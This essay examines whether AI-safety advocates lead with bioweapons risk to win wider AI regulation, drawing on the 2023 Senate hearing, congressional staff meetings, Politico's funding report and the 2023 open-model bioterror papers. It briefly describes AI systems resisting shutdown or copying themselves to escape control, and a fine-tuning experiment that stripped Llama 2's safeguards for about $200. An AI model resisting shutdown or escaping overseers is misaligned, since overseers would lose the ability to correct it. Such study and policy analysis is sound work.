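# Bioweapons as the Lead Argument for Regulating AI: Strategy, Honesty and Credibility

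## The charge and how to test it

Since about 2023, people who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence have often opened their case with biological weapons. They argue that a chatbot trained on the scientific literature could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, and that better chatbots will do this more reliably for more people. They conclude that governments should require developers to test their most capable models and put safeguards on the dangerous ones before release. Semafor reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that by November 2023 American officials and leading AI companies were citing biological weapons as a reason for caution about releasing models openly, and that Vice President Kamala Harris had warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons".

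Many of the people who make this argument belong to a loose movement called AI safety, made up of researchers, campaigners, lobbyists and donors who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Some of them work inside AI companies. Much of the movement worries less about terrorists than about AI systems that escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Critics infer from this that advocates use bioweapons as a wedge, an argument chosen because it wins acceptance for a measure whose main purpose is something else.

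### Why misuse is easier to explain than misalignment

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, and the system does what its user asks. An example is a terrorist getting laboratory advice from a chatbot. In misalignment, the system pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps because training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, and misalignment is its usual cause. A system that copies itself onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown is misaligned, and if nobody can get it back, people have lost control of it.

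The remedies also differ. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, remove dangerous biology from the training data, and check who is using the product. These measures hinder terrorists but do very little about a system whose own aims have gone wrong. Other measures, such as testing before release or a duty to report serious incidents, help with both problems, and the dispute over wedges is entirely about these shared measures.

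In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023), Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, writes that governments think of AI systems as powerful guns that also produce money. He says that keeping the guns away from bad people makes sense to them, but that the guns going rogue "isn't a threat model they have at all, unless you explain it".

Misuse involves a human villain and has precedents. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, without causing casualties. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American addresses and killed five people. The worry about published instructions also has a precedent. Semafor compares the AI debate with one in the 1990s, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet.

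Governments also already have laws and agencies that deal with bioweapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development and stockpiling. In the United States, the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy divides its goals among fifteen federal agencies, with the health department leading on pandemics and the Defense Department on weapons. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this arrangement a muddle that no single body coordinates. That may well be true, but it also means that advocates can approach many officials whose jobs already include the subject. The same article describes a "taboo", a revulsion that has helped keep states from using the biological weapons they possessed. Advocates don't have to create that feeling, and since Covid-19 officials have known from experience what a pandemic does.

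Loss of control had almost none of this in 2023. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* notes that disease reporting has mandatory standards and well-known bodies to receive the reports, while no international law prohibits developing dangerous AI systems. The gap in official attention persisted. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, notes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that a recent ministerial declaration by the G7 group of rich democracies covered cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons but not loss of control.

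A legible risk is one that officials and company leaders can readily understand and act on. Biological misuse is highly legible, but we can infer little from that about how likely it is. Aum's attack failed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observes that bioterrorism has been extremely rare and that hype seldom helps manage the risk.

### The charge at full strength

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises the sharpest suspicion about motive in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn checked the biological citations in a prominent policy paper on the open release of powerful models and found that none was good evidence. Much of the work was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 1a3orn gives two possible explanations. The innocent one is that a worried funder paid for honest research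 that turned out to be badly designed. The other is that the funder got what it wanted, "'science' that's good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote", to support a goal it had already chosen. 1a3orn allows that the truth may lie between the two.

Samin, who writes from inside the movement, makes the part of the charge about concealment. He writes that some advocates propose AI rules without mentioning existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), hoping to build frameworks they can later use to address it. He calls this dishonest and thinks it also fails to achieve its own aim. In one of his examples, lawmakers accept that AI plus bioweapons is bad and pass a law about it. A company then sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. The law has achieved its purpose, but AI development continues and a later system escapes its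 overseers anyway. To prevent that, the advocates would have to go back to the same officials, explain that there was a larger danger all along, deal with their surprise at hearing it only now, and get everyone to reopen a settled law. Samin later added notes saying that his views had shifted and that the post no longer fully represents them.

A wider version of the charge concerns money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she considers an AI doom industry, describes hundreds of groups pressing for strict regulation or moratoriums, with much of their funding traceable to a few donors. Fortune (2025) reports her figure of more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, which she names as by far the largest donor, rejected the suggestion that it was spreading science-fiction gloom. This version of the charge does not depend on biology. The figure is also weak evidence of motive, because donors can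 fund sincere arguments as easily as cynical ones.

The combined accusation runs as follows. Advocates believe that AI may escape human control, but they expect lawmakers to find this outlandish. So they pick a danger lawmakers already dread, pay for research that makes it look urgent, and use it to obtain powers over all highly capable models. They don't say why they want those powers, so lawmakers consent to a project nobody has described to them. No single critic says all of this, but an advocate ought to be able to answer this version. 1a3orn suspects the hidden goal is a ban on open models, while Samin shares the fear of extinction and wants his colleagues to say so openly.

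### Four questions

The accusation bundles several claims that can come apart:

1. Do the advocates fear something else more than biological attack?
2. Did they choose the biological argument because it persuades?
3. Does the measure they want reach beyond biology?
4. Did they tell the audience?

Evidence about what advocates fear most should come from what they write for one another, how they spend their money, and what they said before the campaign. Their testimony to a committee is poor evidence because the charge is that they tailor their argument to that audience. It is hardest to establish that they deliberately chose to lead with bioweapons. A strategy memo would show this, as would a draft in which one danger replaces another, or a consistent gap between private and public emphasis. It is easier to check whether a measure reaches beyond biology, because anyone can read the text. If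 the law would still require developers to test for other dangers, or cover every model above a certain amount of training computation, after every mention of biology was struck out, it has a wider reach.

Even if the answer to all three questions were yes, the advocates would not be guilty of deceit. Coalitions normally bring together groups with different priorities. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, an old science-policy group, held a roundtable on AI and biology with the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The two groups need not agree on which dangers matter most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, names the institute as a partner at the start, and the institute's larger worries were public knowledge. A reader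 who cares only about pathogens can judge the findings on their merits. Competent persuasion also involves choosing the argument that a particular listener will find strongest, which is honest so long as the speaker believes it.

The accusation of deceit therefore depends on whether the audience knew of the advocate's larger fear. An advocate may name that fear in the same meeting, have published it where a diligent aide would find it, say nothing about it, or deny it when asked. Only the denial is a lie in the ordinary sense. Silence may be just a matter of manners, unless the listener would have decided differently with the full story.

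[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Silence can look like a matter of manners until one asks whether the listener would have decided differently with the full story."]

Samin describes an official who agrees to delay the economic benefits of AI until models stop helping with bioweapons, and then learns that the advocates want the delay to continue for unrelated reasons. That official had an obvious interest in knowing this earlier. One commenter on Samin's post replies that people in politics say what suits their side all the time, so nobody would feel cheated. That is fair enough for a trade association, whose listeners know to discount what it says, but weaker for a researcher whom a committee has invited as a neutral expert.

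### Innocent explanations

Some advocates lead with biology because it is what they care about. Richard Moulange, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, manages AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and contributes on the same topic to the International AI Safety Report. He does not use pathogens as a stand-in for other AI risks. Wanting to be understood is not suspicious in itself either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) openly aims to make biological risks "understandable and tangible" to policymakers without using scare tactics.

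Sincere concern about bioweapons can show in the policies an advocate supports. DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering, does a good deal against biological misuse but little about misaligned AI. An advocate who raises biology only to advance concerns about misaligned AI has little reason to spend effort on screening. Segerie's main complaint is that nobody will talk about loss of control, but Segerie also complains that governments have still not made screening compulsory, which suggests concern about both risks.

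Someone may also lead with bioweapons because they expect that danger first, even if they regard loss of control as worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took roughly this view of the timing in 2023. After biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, it judged their current effect small but thought serious risk might arrive within two to three years, rather than five or more. 1a3orn objects that Anthropic published none of the data behind this judgement. That is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but it gives little reason to doubt that Anthropic believed it. Dated predictions help test whether timing explains the emphasis on bioweapons, particularly when the same document predicts that loss of control will come later.

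Biological risk is also comparatively easy to test. Researchers can measure uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. They give one group the internet and another group the internet and a chatbot, then compare the results. Misalignment can't be tested with such a simple comparison, because the tester has to work out how a system would behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen. A company or regulator that wants a rule with a definite trigger will therefore tend to focus on biology, even if it gives no thought to public relations. Measurable risks are usually persuasive too, which makes it harder to tell whether biology was chosen because it can be tested or because it persuades people.

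### The search for a written plan

The best evidence of a wedge strategy would be a document in which an advocate recommends the biological argument as a way to win wider oversight. A non-exhaustive search found none. Strategy memos rarely become public, so the lack of one is only modest evidence in the advocates' favour.

The same tactic does appear in general terms. Another commenter on Samin's post recommends starting with immediate concerns and misuse, because early rules on those would probably "lay the groundwork" for more complicated ones about existential risk. This is very nearly the plan the critics describe, but the example is deepfakes, and the commenter is anonymous and has no visible connection to any campaign. After talking to people in Washington, Samin himself conceded that it might be fine to use other risks "to get you into the room", provided that one then talks about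 existential risk as well, which stops the tactic from being deceptive.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath, 2023), Orpheus, an advocate then working with the Center for AI Safety, distinguishes telling people what one actually thinks from conveying "a set of beliefs that will land well with your audience", and reports that colleagues in Washington discouraged the former. This supports the suspicion that advocates are selectively candid, but it does not show that anyone selected biology in this way.

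Segerie goes further on concealment, writing that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him obscure it in public. He admits that his own has done so. But his main example doesn't fit the charge well. About ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation to gain access to officials, and they named no specific risk for fear of putting those officials off. CeSIA declined to sign. If these groups had seen bioweapons as a reliable way to get officials' attention, they would have had good reason to mention them in the submission.

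## Washington in 2023: a Senate hearing, staff meetings and a press investigation

On 25 July 2023, three witnesses testified under oath to a United States Senate subcommittee about what they thought AI might do to the world. Each had also submitted a written statement beforehand, so anyone can compare the risks they raised first with the ones they feared most.

The subcommittee belongs to the Senate Judiciary Committee and deals with privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety promises at the White House. Blumenthal thought the promises were vague and unenforceable, and he wanted the hearing to help him write binding law. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer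 scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had already made their larger fear public by signing a statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised that May, warning of a risk of extinction from AI.

### What the witnesses wrote

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei grouped AI's risks by when he expected them to arise. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. Within two to three years, he expected AI systems to become so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Later, as systems gained autonomy and could act directly on the world, people might struggle to control them, and at the extreme, a powerful enough system might threaten humanity.

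He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group. His evidence was the Anthropic study whose missing data 1a3orn complained about. The company and its biosecurity specialists had spent six months studying the hard steps in making a biological weapon, which take expertise that isn't available from Google or a textbook. They found that current models could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that later models would supply all the missing pieces unless developers put safeguards in place. He described the findings only in general terms and offered any senator a private briefing. There are good reasons to keep such details out of a public hearing, but without them the subcommittee couldn't check the extrapolation, which came from a company that sells these models.

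Amodei was much briefer about the long-term risks. He wrote that they might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". He thought policymakers would find them hard to handle because they were abstract and distant. He suggested approaching them "indirectly", by working first on nearer dangers that would "serve as practice".

A critic looking for a written plan will find that sentence closer to one than the forum comments are. Amodei was telling legislators that he preferred to present them with the nearer danger partly because the further one was hard to legislate about. But he said so openly, in a document addressed to them. The word "practice" can also be read innocently, since an agency that has learned to test models for help with bioweapons will probably be better at testing them for attempts to escape, whatever argument persuaded Congress to set it up.

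His recommendations have the same structure. He wanted mandatory safety tests during a model's development and before its release. The tests would prioritize biology and other national-security risks, because these were imminent and severe. They could also cover bias, child safety and copyright, and measure whether an autonomous system could escape control. On the fifth page he warned that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Samin's imagined official, who learns too late what else the advocates wanted, could have read most of it in the same document.

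Bengio gave much more attention to loss of control. His *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described three scenarios that worried him: deliberate misuse, with bioweapons as one example among several; unintended harm from faulty or biased tools; and loss of control, which he thought could arrive in as little as a few years. In his account, a system that is given a goal works out that it can't achieve it if people turn it off, so staying on becomes a goal as well, though nobody asked for it. This puts the system in conflict with anyone who tries to turn it off. Developers can try to repair the original goal, but they usually find a loophole only after the system has exploited it, and with a superhuman system they may get very few attempts.

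Bengio's proposals match this fear. He wanted licences for people and companies working with highly capable systems, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. He also wanted strict rules or bans on building very advanced systems prone to developing their own goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. That last proposal would make little sense as a way to stop terrorists, and Bengio didn't present it as one.

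He also blurs the line between the two dangers, and the wedge charge depends on that line being clear. One of his examples is an autonomous system that orders DNA over the internet and hires people, who may not understand their role, to help assemble a lethal pathogen. Elsewhere Bengio asks whether anyone could be sure that a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account could not design a bioweapon. If a runaway system might kill people with an engineered pathogen, someone who mainly fears runaway systems has a sincere reason to care about pathogens.

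Russell began his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) with control, telling the senators he had spent a decade on the question of how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. In his summary, he warned that building artificial general intelligence (machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect) without knowing how to control it could end in human extinction. He raised biology later, among the risks from current systems, after bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs. He wanted regulators to take any system that gives guidance on biological or chemical weapons off the market, but he wanted the same for systems that defame real people, so biology had no special status among his proposals.

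### What the senators asked about

In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal's remarks combine the danger from pathogens with the fear of losing control of AI, which complicates the claim that lawmakers could take in only the first. He opened by saying that the word he kept hearing from people at home was "scary", and that what held their attention was the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", perhaps creating pandemic viruses. No witness had spoken yet, although Blumenthal had read their statements. He later asked about a system that might, "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", and whether the law should require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

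Samin had written that governments don't think about AI systems going rogue unless somebody explains it to them. The chair of this subcommittee clearly thought about it, at least as an image, and believed his constituents did too. It is harder to tell whether he would have used his political influence to address it.

The senators gave biology less attention than Amodei had asked for. Four of them spoke, and only Blumenthal raised biological weapons. His most specific question about them was whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test models, since Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts while another company had apparently used graduate students. But his first question to all three witnesses was about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about deepfaked political videos and scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee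 asked about privacy and musicians, and described a country singer who had to refresh a playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

Hawley began his first round with Google's investment in Anthropic, which Amodei agreed was roughly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. His national security questions were about computer chips and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He then asked about Kenyan workers who had been paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. He did not ask about bioweapons, the risk Amodei had chosen to emphasize.

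Blumenthal also conflated different dangers. He told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and he described it in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals. None of them had put it that firmly. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI in biology. He answered that truly autonomous systems would come later, though possibly not much later, and Bengio said they could take a few years or a couple of decades.

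The correction didn't spread widely. In *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump wrote that Amodei had spoken of "longer-term risks to humanity" and gave bioweapons as the example, though he had put the two in separate categories. Amodei isn't to blame for the firm's summary, but a witness who dwells on one danger and mentions the other in passing makes them easy to confuse. Disclosure in a written statement is worth less if most of the audience sees only a shortened version.

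Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do. According to the committee's transcript, Amodei returned to testing, which he called a "scaffolding" that could hold many different concerns. He said that after starting with tests for one thing, you can eventually "test for a much, much wider range of concerns". His list included misinformation, biology and systems that copy themselves. This plainly describes how a measure justified by one danger can grow to cover others. Amodei was speaking publicly to Hawley, who had spent part of the afternoon attacking Amodei's investors. Hawley thanked him and then asked about data rights.

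### What people reported afterwards

Accounts of the hearing varied by source. Axios (2023) had previewed it that morning as a story about lawmakers who wanted a cautious approach. FedScoop (2023), which covers government technology, led with Russell's point that no public agency could match the money going into private AI systems. The two senators' offices emphasized their own concerns. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* starts with election security, while Hawley's staff, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stressed Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs.

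Safety advocates saw the July hearing as a discussion of extinction risk. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the witnesses and senators for discussing existential risks substantively. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular within that movement, had expected to note only a handful of relevant quotations, but reports in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* that the senators and witnesses spent "a surprising amount" of time on the subject. If the bioweapons argument was meant to raise existential risk with senators indirectly, it was hardly needed, because they were already discussing it openly. In December, Bengio addressed a second paper, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), to a Senate forum whose title included "Alignment" and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

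### Private meetings with staff

A public hearing leaves a transcript. There is much less evidence about private meetings with a senator's staff, where an advocate with something to hide could hide it more easily.

The fullest account is the dialogue by Orpheus and hath. Orpheus is Akash Wasil, who had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. The trip was his own idea, though the Center approved it. He emailed technology-policy staffers he didn't know and was impressed by how many replied. Most were fairly junior, and only a few were legislative directors.

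Wasil told them he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. Once the extinction statement, which he had helped draft, was out, he cited it. He also described the licensing scheme he was writing up for a federal consultation. He rarely made his main point loss of control, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He says he included these ideas in a longer list of dangers rather than hiding them, and that he would probably emphasise them more if he did it again.

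He softened the message, as critics suspect advocates do, but he did it with the phrase "global security", and his account never mentions bioweapons. The phrase is broad enough to cover pathogens, cyberattacks and rogue systems, and he would apparently have given the full list to any staffer who asked what it meant.

Wasil had expected people to laugh when he raised extinction, but they mostly didn't. Staffers often asked him to say more about it. Others wanted to know about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Some said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some said they worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. But many were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and didn't intend to work on it themselves. About a tenth of offices were interested enough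 to consider legislation, and he counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill.

If that is right, the main obstacle in 2023 was that staffers had many other priorities, and disbelief was less of a problem than advocates feared. Wasil's meetings are evidence against the assumption that lawmakers would have dismissed plain talk about loss of control, which was the advocates' best excuse for avoiding such talk.

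Before the trip, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought that talking to policymakers was important and neglected, but found the question confusing. Several encouraged him, particularly if he used certain tactics. One fairly prominent person told him not to go. The usual worry was that a clumsy newcomer would damage everyone's reputation. He agreed that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, but he was surprised by how strong the pressure against directness was. None of the advice he reports was to talk about biology.

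This account is one man's recollection, and Wasil had no way of knowing what staffers said after he left. He acknowledges that congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. People who answer an email about AI from a safety group are also likely to be more interested than their colleagues. Even the count is uncertain, since the interviewer at one point says 60 to 80 and Wasil doesn't correct this. His impression that Congress was unusually open-minded is therefore the least reliable part of his account. His admission that he played down loss of control is more believable, because it does him no credit with the readers he was writing for.

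Wasil changed his advice in a later review of the dialogue. He thought officials by then accepted that AI mattered for national security, so advocates should explain particular dangers, especially misalignment. He says Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure America develops it first, on the view that the threat comes from rivals who might. In his view this fails for AI mainly because a misaligned system is dangerous to whoever builds it. This suggests that leading with misuse has a practical drawback, apart from any concern about honesty. An official who has heard only about terrorists and pathogens could sensibly conclude that the country should build AI faster and guard it more closely.

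The Center for AI Policy was doing similar work. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* introduces a conversation with two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, who had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were drafting a model bill. The introduction leaves out which risks those staffers found convincing, so it shows little more than that Wasil was not alone in this work. The Center was at least open about its concerns, as its praise for the July hearing shows. A cleaner test would be to lead with extinction and see who listens, as the campaign group ControlAI later did.

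### Politico follows the money

In October 2023 Politico examined who was paying for this advice. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the biological research that 1a3orn criticised, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. The arrangement is legal, and other organisations also fund congressional fellows.

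Politico documented the placements well. The three chief lieutenants on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the government, $5.5 million in April 2023 to research risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity.

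The actions of Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, look more like a wedge strategy than anything at the July hearing. In April, he emailed colleagues at another policy network a licensing plan designed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. In September, he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

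Nothing in Politico's report shows that Alstott testified in order to sell the licensing plan. Together, the two events suggest a broad plan circulated privately and a frightening biological story told in public, but the details favor him. Politico describes the testimony as being about existential risk, so he was open about the larger subject and used biology as his leading example. Dozens of staffers had the plan months before he testified. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted it kept private because it wasn't finished. That is an ordinary reason, though asking people to keep his name off it as well is bound to make outsiders curious.

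More broadly, Politico claimed that the network was steering Congress towards remote catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, possibly to the benefit of the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, said that licensing would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". The evidence of actual influence was modest, although the headline used the phrase "took over Washington". Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum, and according to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would help draft legislation. Politico named no bill that a fellow had changed.

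In response to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that somewhat complicates these statements, because it invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so it is weak evidence that the fellowship screened for belief, but it does show what kind of candidate the funder hoped to find.

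The congressional offices mostly said that fellows worked under supervision and that senators made their own decisions. Blumenthal's spokesman wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's plan for AI licensing. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy and was mainly supporting Young's work on a national biotechnology commission. That account doesn't fit the idea that biosecurity posts were cover for a campaign about AI.

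The money matters here mainly because it made separate warnings less independent than they looked. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who controlled how RAND spent both grants, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September. A senator who heard about biological risk from Anthropic, then from RAND, and then from a fellow in the office might reasonably have counted three opinions, though it would have been safer to count fewer. Agreement among these people was weaker evidence than it seemed, although the connections don't make the warnings false and RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the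 fellows, which seems an easy remedy.

Politico's investigation also fits the wedge charge badly. The critics in it complained that the network talked about the apocalypse too much, and they thought it was the funding that was hidden.

### The four questions in this case

Bengio, Russell and Wasil feared loss of control more than biological attack, or at least made it the centre of their work. It is less clear which danger Amodei feared more. He had signed the extinction statement, but he never ranked the two dangers for the senators, and he stressed biological risk, which his company had spent six months studying.

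He is also the only one of the four who led with biology. He gave timing and severity as his reasons, and in the same statement he conceded that the long-term risks were hard to make policy about. He probably also chose biology because it persuades, but I don't see how anyone could separate the two motives using the testimony alone.

Most of what they proposed went well beyond biology. Bengio wanted governments to monitor and restrict some work by biotechnology and drug companies to guard against bioweapons, but this was the last item on a long list. Without the bioweapons passages, Amodei's testing regime would still examine models for bias and for the ability to escape control, and Bengio's and Wasil's licensing schemes would hardly change.

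At the hearing, Amodei told the subcommittee about the larger fear, the wider tests and the possible slowdown, so his audience knew about them and critics can fault only his emphasis. It is less clear what the audience knew in the staff meetings. Wasil says he mentioned loss of control without stressing it, and only the staffers could tell us whether they noticed.

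## The 2023 papers on open models and bioterrorism

Amodei had asked the senators to trust an extrapolation from experiments they couldn't see. In the same months, academic researchers made a similar case in papers that anyone could read. A critic who read those papers closely found that their evidence was thin, but by then policy papers were already citing it.

The dispute was mostly about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. A company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and fix faults while a model stays on its own servers, but not after it publishes the weights, which it can't take back. If chatbots help bioterrorists, open release is therefore the hardest kind of access to justify.

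### Two experiments and an essay

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, helped conceive both experiments. He also holds positions at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening DNA orders. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise from an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and reported what they had learned. The chatbots gave them a good deal of relevant information, mostly without resistance.

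No group worked with the internet alone, and the students could also search the web on their own devices, so the results don't isolate what the chatbots added. In the methods section, the authors call this a qualitative exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They are far bolder in the abstract, where they conclude that chatbots will make pandemic-capable viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Later in the paper, they concede that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the process, which they attribute mainly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses.

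Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. They wanted developers to leave the most dangerous publications out of the training data, and estimated that excluding less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large biomedical index, would remove nearly all the risk. They also wanted every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) is an essay by a doctoral researcher at Oxford and reports no experiment. Sandbrink distinguished chatbots, which may bring existing knowledge to more people, from biological design tools, specialised models trained on biological data that may let experts make agents worse than any found in nature. In the first version, from June 2023, he described GPT-4 as "already able" to give information that could have helped past weapons programmes.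 In a later version he wrote only that such models might do this, called the risks largely speculative, and asked for controlled studies. He also pointed out that the MIT exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. He wanted DNA screening to be compulsory and thought independent evaluations before release could help. He asked developers and policymakers to weigh the benefits of open release against its risks.

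The second experiment came in October. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people for a hackathon at MIT. Some knew no biology and some were graduate students in the field. They played terrorists who stated their intentions openly, and they questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released that year. One version had its ordinary safeguards, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been trained further to remove them.

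The experiment was meant to show what would happen if a future model with excellent safeguards were released with open weights. No such model existed, so the experiment used an ordinary model and questions so blatantly malicious that even weak safeguards would catch them. The ordinary version almost always refused, and Spicy nearly always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model. This result about safeguards is useful even without a comparison with a search engine.

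It is less clear how much the stripped model helped. In one to three hours, no participant gathered enough information to succeed at the task, although one came very close. When participants missed something, the authors asked Spicy themselves and found that it could answer if asked correctly. They judged that it could guide a user through the whole plan in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which takes much of the expertise that a novice lacks. Again, there was no comparison group with only the internet.

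This paper proposed that a developer that published a model's weights, or let someone steal them, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, whoever caused it, and should have to carry insurance. Gopal and colleagues took the idea from nuclear power. Premiums would at first depend on what a model could do in biology, but the rule would apply to catastrophe "from any cause", and premiums would rise as other dangers became foreseeable. The measure would remain largely intact without any mention of biology. The paper set all this out openly, but one afternoon with 17 volunteers is limited evidence for so broad a rule.

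### Following the footnotes

1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* begins with two tests for evidence about chatbots and bioweapons. The evidence should show that a chatbot gives people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine, a textbook or a video, and that lack of information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and skilled work, even perfect instruction can remove only the other 0.1%. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where governments needn't censor physics textbooks because they can control refined uranium. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had argued in a paper that developing a working weapon is much harder than acquiring the basic knowledge, but 1a3orn could find no mention of the paper on the forums where people worried most about the subject.

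1a3orn checked the biological citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several of the cited documents didn't support the sentences citing them. The paper cited OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-4 as showing that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but OpenAI had written that it re-engineered some compounds that were publicly available online. As 1a3orn observes, this suggests, if anything, that GPT-4 adds little to what people can already do with an internet connection.

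1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of this evidence because the company at least claimed to have compared access to its models with access to the internet. But without the data, outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by a "small" effect, or whether its experts had spent as long looking for the same things with a search engine.

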